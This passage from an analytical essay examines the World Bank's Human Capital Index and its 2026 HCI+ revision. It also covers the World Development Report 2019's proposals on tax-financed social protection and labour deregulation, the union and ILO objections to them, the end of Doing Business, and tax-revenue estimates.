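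A rival measure leaves wages out of its formula. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published it in *The Lancet* on 24 September 2018, less than three weeks before the Bank's launch. It estimates how many years a person can expect to live between the ages of 20 and 64, adjusted for health, years of schooling and learning. Finland came first in 2016 with 28 years, and the United States had dropped from 6th place in 1990 to 27th. Both measures draw on data about mortality, health, education and learning (IHME 2018). But IHME covered 195 countries and went back to 1990, so its results could be used to track countries' progress, whereas the Bank's first index covered only a single point in time.

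### How the Bank has revised the index

The Bank has since dealt with some of these complaints. A national average can hide large differences between rich and poor families, so *A Socioeconomic Disaggregation of the World Bank Human Capital Index* (D'Souza, Gatti and Kraay, 2019) split the scores of 51 countries by socioeconomic status. Differences within countries accounted for roughly a third of the total variation. The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index 2020 Update* added changes over time and simulations of the damage from COVID-19. It also added a measure of how much people use their human capital at work, which showed wide gaps between men and women.

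In February 2026 the Bank expanded the index into the Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+). The original stopped at age 18, but the new index continues to 65 and adds university education, employment and learning on the job. A country can score up to 50 points for health, 188 for education and 87 for employment, or 325 in total. Ten more points correspond to about 10 percent higher earnings, and the effect compounds over larger gaps. The world average is 186, and scores run from 80 in Afghanistan and 89 in Chad to 284 in Japan.

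The World Bank also changed the benchmark. It now compares each country mainly with strong performers at a similar income level, which is more realistic than using an ideal that even Singapore did not reach. Vietnam, for example, scores 82 points more than South Africa, which is about equally rich. The Bank says on the cover of its brief that the average child will forgo 47 percent of her potential earnings, but in the text it says that she could earn 47 percent more. Only the second claim fits the arithmetic, and it means that she will forgo 32 percent of her potential earnings.

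The new version of the index includes employment. According to the World Bank's *Five things you can learn from the new Human Capital Index Plus*, people in wage employment build skills about twice as fast as those in informal self-employment. Worldwide, women score higher than men on health and education but lower overall (175 against 194), because fewer women have jobs and those who do are more likely to work informally.

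The Bank now estimates that people acquire roughly half of their human capital at work, so good jobs are one of its main sources. This complicates the order of priorities in the 2018 report, which called for governments to build human capital so that people could get good jobs. A country that improves its nurseries and schools but leaves most adults in informal work will gain much less from those improvements.

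About 28 countries had expressed interest in the World Bank's Human Capital Project by the launch in 2018, and the network had more than 100 governments by October 2026, according to the Bank. Yet nutrition, learning or workforce skills got worse in 86 of 129 low- and middle-income countries between 2010 and 2025, the World Bank (2026) reported when it launched the new index. That period began eight years before the first ranking and includes the pandemic's school closures, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of the Bank's campaign.

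## How would the report protect workers and pay for it, and why did unions object?

The World Development Report 2019 proposed that governments finance basic protection from general taxes, so that people would have it whatever their job. Unions objected because, in exchange, employers would contribute less and could dismiss workers more easily. The argument for tax-financed protection is strong, but the argument for looser labour law is much weaker in poor countries, which, on the Bank's own figures, could not afford the protection that is supposed to come first.

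### Why payroll insurance misses most workers

Most contributory schemes descend from those that Bismarck introduced in Germany in the 1880s. An employer deducts a contribution from each wage, adds its own and pays both into a fund. The worker's pension or sick pay depends on her record of contributions. A street vendor has no employer, so she never builds one up. Even in upper-middle-income countries, social insurance reaches only 28 percent of the poorest people, according to the World Bank. Contributions also raise the cost of hiring someone legally, which gives small firms a reason to stay informal.

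Michal Rutkowski, the Bank's head of social protection, argued in the IMF's *A new social contract* (2018) that most people would be better off with protection that does not depend on their work, because informality has barely declined.

Some advocates for informal workers thought this required too little of companies. WIEGO, a network that supports such workers, argues in *How draft WDR 2019 got it wrong* that cutting the link with employers completely could make the poorest even more vulnerable. It proposes dividing the cost among informal workers, the state and capital. India already has a similar arrangement. Builders pay a levy of at least 1 percent of construction costs into welfare funds for building workers, many of whom have no fixed employer, although state governments have left much of the money unspent.

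### From a guaranteed minimum to voluntary saving

The Bank's team proposed protection in layers, with taxes paying for the lowest and individuals for the highest:

| Layer | Who pays | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed social minimum | Taxpayers | Keep people out of extreme poverty |
| Basic insurance | Taxpayers for the poor, with smaller subsidies for others | Cover large losses, such as illness, disability or a destitute old age |
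| Mandated saving and insurance | Workers who earn enough | Stop income from collapsing after a job loss or retirement |
| Voluntary saving | Individuals, with encouragement from the state | Add to the rest |

This design keeps contributions, but people who have never contributed still receive some support. Mobile phones have made the top layer more practical. Kenya's Mbao Pension Plan, for example, lets informal workers save as little as 20 shillings a day by phone.

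The social minimum could take several forms, which in Rutkowski's range run from a guaranteed minimum income, which shrinks as a household earns more, to a universal basic income (UBI), which everyone receives in full. If the guaranteed minimum income is $100 a month and the state withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, a household earning $60 receives $70 in benefits, and payments stop at earnings of $200.

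A guaranteed minimum income is cheaper, but officials have to know what people earn, and informal workers have no payslips. Many governments therefore use a proxy means test, which estimates income from visible signs of wealth, such as the material of a roof. The ITUC objected that these tests wrongly exclude large numbers of poor people, and that the Bank's team worried far more about benefits going to people who were not poor enough. It also called progressive universalism, the policy of starting with the poorest and then extending coverage, "anything but universal". That criticism is unfair to the policy as intended, but reasonable if the money runs out after the first stage.

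A universal basic income (UBI) avoids the problem of identifying the poor, but it is expensive. The team estimated that a UBI for adults alone would cost 9.6 percent of GDP in low-income countries and 3.5 percent in upper-middle-income ones. The share is higher in poor countries because a payment large enough to help a poor household is larger relative to the average income. Low-income countries typically collect about 13 percent of GDP in taxes, so a UBI would use roughly three-quarters of their tax revenue.

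The team is therefore right that a UBI would be "fiscally prohibitive" for emerging economies, but "untested" is a slight exaggeration. Iran began paying cash to nearly all its citizens in 2010, when it cut energy subsidies, and Mongolia briefly shared out mining revenue in a similar way, though neither scheme stayed universal.

### Easier dismissal in return for public protection

Labour law also gives workers a crude form of insurance. Having to pay months of severance discourages firms from dismissing workers and gives those they do dismiss something to live on. The report proposes that the state provide this insurance instead, by replacing severance pay with unemployment benefits. Governments could then relax the rules on dismissal. Denmark has long combined generous benefits with easy dismissal.

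Severance pay has three defects. It comes from a single firm, which may be bankrupt when the payment is due, whereas an unemployment fund spreads the cost over many firms. The amount usually depends on how long a worker held the job and hardly at all on how long they are unemployed. Informal workers do not receive it.

The final overview says cautiously that, as public protection improves, labour regulation "could, where appropriate, be made more balanced". GlobalMarkets' *World Bank sparks row over 'too strict' labour rules* quotes blunter passages, which say that onerous rules on hiring and dismissal create "structural rigidities" and that countries with burdensome dismissal procedures tend to have smaller technology-intensive sectors. These are correlations, and countries with strict dismissal rules differ from others in many ways.

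The economists Ricardo Caballero, Kevin Cowan, Eduardo Engel and Alejandro Micco measured how quickly industries in 60 countries adjust their workforce after a shock, on the theory that productivity grows as workers leave shrinking firms for expanding ones. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of job security, or from fairly loose rules to fairly strict ones, slowed the adjustment by about a third and cut annual productivity growth by about 1 percentage point, a large effect.

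But the economists found this effect only in countries with a strong rule of law. Where the rule of law was weak, the same change made a negligible difference, presumably because employers could ignore the rules. The Bank's proposal to relax labour codes would therefore do little for productivity in countries that barely enforce them, including many of the Bank's poorer borrowers.

### What the critics said

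According to the ITUC, the early drafts recommended lowering minimum wages and letting employers opt out of them if, for instance, they shared profits with staff. The drafts also favoured British-style zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. In the Bretton Woods Project's *A letter to the World Bank*, global unions, charities and academics asked the Bank to rewrite the report "to instead promote decent work and inequality reduction". They also complained that seven of the eight consultations listed so far were in Europe, mostly with governments.

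The unions felt particularly ignored. Peter Bakvis of the ITUC wrote for the Bretton Woods Project that in March 2018 the team cancelled a meeting with 38 union economists a few hours before it was due to begin. A consultation took place only after the ITUC's general secretary appealed to Kim and the press took an interest. The unions then sent 27 pages of comments.

The ITUC objected mainly that the final text treated employers' retreat from social protection as a result of technology, when companies had chosen it. According to the ITUC, Uber misclassifies employees as independent contractors, and Walmart pays poverty wages knowing that social assistance will make up the difference. If the state takes over more of the cost, such companies receive a larger subsidy. The Bank team's plan to tax platform firms like other companies partly answered this objection, but a general tax on profits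 does not penalise a firm for treating its workers badly.

The ILO said it remained concerned about the Bank's approach to labour regulation, informality and social protection. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's vision of work leaves it isolated from the international community* quotes the ILO as saying that deregulated labour markets with only minimal assistance and insurance would have "high human and economic costs". In a statement to the Bank's 2018 annual meetings, the ILO called for labour regulation that covers more workers and for better compliance. Both institutions saw that the law protected a minority, but the ILO wanted to extend the protection, while the Bank's team wanted to move much of it out of labour law.

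The report's emphasis on human capital also drew feminist criticism. Shahra Razavi and Silke Staab pointed out that the report does not mention the unpaid care that builds human capital. Women do 76.2 percent of that work worldwide, according to ILO figures that the Bretton Woods Project cites.

Rutkowski replied to the unions at a meeting in Bali, which Edwards covered. He said that the recommendations were about informal workers, whose needs were "far more dire" than those of people with collective agreements. He saw nothing in the report that went against unions' efforts to win better rights, but said that over-regulation could deepen the division between protected and unprotected workers. *Vast role for governments*, an article in the magazine Development and Cooperation, also argues that the ITUC misread the report as market dogma. It describes the report as "quite statist", given the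 report's demands for more public spending, universal protection and better taxation.

Rutkowski was right about who is most in need, but it does not follow that informal workers gain when formal workers lose their protection. To show that, the Bank needed evidence that labour law was keeping people out of formal jobs.

### Does labour regulation keep people informal?

For the World Development Report 2013, *Jobs*, Bank economists reviewed the research on labour regulation and concluded that most estimates of its effect on employment levels were "insignificant or modest". They said that, within a wide range, somewhat stricter or looser rules make little difference to efficiency, but that rules at either extreme do damage. The ITUC complained that the 2019 draft revived the opposite view without trying to refute this evidence.

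The two reports do not flatly contradict each other. Rules can leave the number of jobs unchanged and still slow the movement of workers to better firms, which is what the 60-country study measured. They can also favour people who already have jobs over young people looking for work. But the 2013 finding undermines any promise that easier dismissal will create many formal jobs, and the 2019 report should have addressed it.

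Another problem is that, in the report's own data, informality persisted while starting a business became easier. Sharan Burrow, the ITUC's general secretary, said these data contradicted the report's faith in deregulation, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *ITUC flays World Bank report on changes in global work conditions*. She had a good point about business regulation, but the data are weaker evidence about labour law, because a country can make it easier to register a company without making it easier to dismiss a worker.

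Brazil offers more direct evidence that a country can formalise work without first weakening workers' rights. Under President Lula, its government repeatedly raised the minimum wage, helped workers into formal employment and paid for many more workplace inspections, as Anner and colleagues describe. A commodity boom helped, so Brazil's experience does not prove that stricter enforcement creates formal jobs.

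The critics won some changes. The Bretton Woods Project credits them with a reversal on zero-hours contracts but otherwise found the final text "strikingly similar" to the drafts. The final overview also endorses the ILO's decent work agenda, which the April draft's overview had not mentioned, but the remark about "structural rigidities" remained.

### The end of Doing Business

Bakvis recognised the argument about labour law from early editions of *Doing Business*, the ranking Djankov founded. The ranking scored countries higher for flexible labour rules until 2009, when the Bank suspended that indicator after protests from unions, the ILO and some governments.

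The Bank abolished the whole ranking in September 2021, when it published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The investigators found that in 2017 Djankov and Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressed staff to change China's data, and that aides to Kim had also applied pressure. China ranked 78th instead of 85th. They also found that in 2019 Djankov had told staff to alter data so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country. No court has tested these findings. Georgieva rejected those about her, and the IMF, which she led by then, kept her in her post.

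The investigation did not cover the World Development Report 2019, and nothing in it shows that anyone altered the report's figures, but it does give readers a reason to check them. Critics also used figures from *Doing Business* on starting a business against the report. Those figures are probably sound enough for that purpose, because a change to China's score would hardly move an average for 103 economies.

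*Business Ready*, the Bank's replacement for the ranking, first appeared in 2024. It gives credit for rules that protect workers as well as rules that suit employers, which is closer to what the unions had wanted.

### Who would pay?

The overview of the World Bank estimates what its tax proposals could raise, including changes to value added tax (VAT), which consumers pay on what they buy:

| Source of revenue | Possible gain | Where |
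|---|---|---|
| More efficient tax systems | 3–5 percent of GDP | Sub-Saharan Africa, on average |
| Fewer VAT exemptions and a uniform rate | More than 3 percent of GDP | Costa Rica and Uruguay |
| Carbon pricing | More than 6 percent of GDP | China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia |
| Property taxes | 3 percent of GDP | Middle-income countries |
| Property taxes | 1 percent of GDP | Poor countries |
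| Ending corporate tax avoidance | $100–240 billion a year | Worldwide |

Governments could also save money by cutting energy subsidies and raise money through excise taxes, which are charges on particular products. In 2017 Saudi Arabia introduced excise taxes of 50 percent on soft drinks and 100 percent on tobacco and energy drinks.

Several of these estimates are less useful than they look. Carbon pricing would raise the most revenue in countries that use a lot of fossil fuel, which are not the countries with the weakest social protection. The property tax figure for middle-income countries seems optimistic, since rich countries collect only about 1 percent of GDP from such taxes on average.

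The ITUC objected most to VAT, because poor families spend a larger share of their income than rich ones and so lose a larger share of it to a tax on spending. Governments often exempt food for this reason, but the team wanted fewer exemptions, which is a defensible position. If a rich family spends $500 a month on food and a poor one $100, exempting food from a 10 percent tax saves the rich family $50 and the poor one $10. A government could instead tax both, give the poor family $10 back and still have $50 left. But the poor family is no worse off only if it receives the payment, and with proxy means tests it may not.

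Multinational companies are a more popular target for taxes. By one estimate in the report, they book about half of their foreign income in places with an effective tax rate below 5 percent. Through such profit shifting, governments lose revenue equal to 4 to 10 percent of the world's corporate income tax. But even the top of that range, $240 billion, was only about 0.3 percent of world output in 2018, so ending profit shifting could not finance a new welfare state.

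The team's basic packages would cost about 15 percent of GDP in low-income countries, roughly double its headline figure of 6 to 8 percent. The headline figure may be right for a typical middle-income country, where the same services cost less relative to income, but the overview does not say so. If a poor African country raised an extra 5 percent of GDP from better tax collection and another 1 percent from property taxes, it would still be 9 percentage points short of covering the packages.

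This shortfall strengthens the unions' case about labour law. A parliament can relax dismissal rules quickly, but a working system of unemployment benefits takes years of tax reform. Workers could easily lose their severance pay and never receive the benefits meant to replace it. The team said that protection should come first, but proposed nothing to hold governments to that order.

The report also underestimated the politics. The World Bank's April draft said of taxing tobacco, energy and digital companies that "the politics are simple too", but the final overview dropped that line. In June 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, withdrew a bill with many tax rises after deadly protests.

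### Taxes and coverage since 2018

Governments have made some progress on profit shifting. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate, and many countries have applied the rules since 2024. In January 2026 negotiators agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from the main cross-border rules, although other countries can still top up the tax on profits earned in their own territory. A companion treaty would have let countries tax the largest companies, including digital ones, according to where their customers are, but it missed its deadline in 2024 and stalled. France, Britain and other countries have their own taxes on digital services. Canada abandoned its digital tax in 2025 under American pressure.

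Social protection has also expanded. The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* found that 52.4 percent of the world's people had at least one benefit in 2023, up from 42.8 percent in 2015. The remaining 3.8 billion people had none in 2023. The Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* counts about 2 billion people in low- and middle-income countries with inadequate or no coverage. Its figure is lower partly because it counts everyone in a household that receives a benefit as covered.

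The ILO found that only 9.7 percent of people in low-income countries had any social protection. It estimated that closing the gap there, including basic health care, would cost another 52.3 percent of GDP a year, more than three times the Bank's 15 percent. No tax reform could raise that much, so the poorest countries would need help from abroad.
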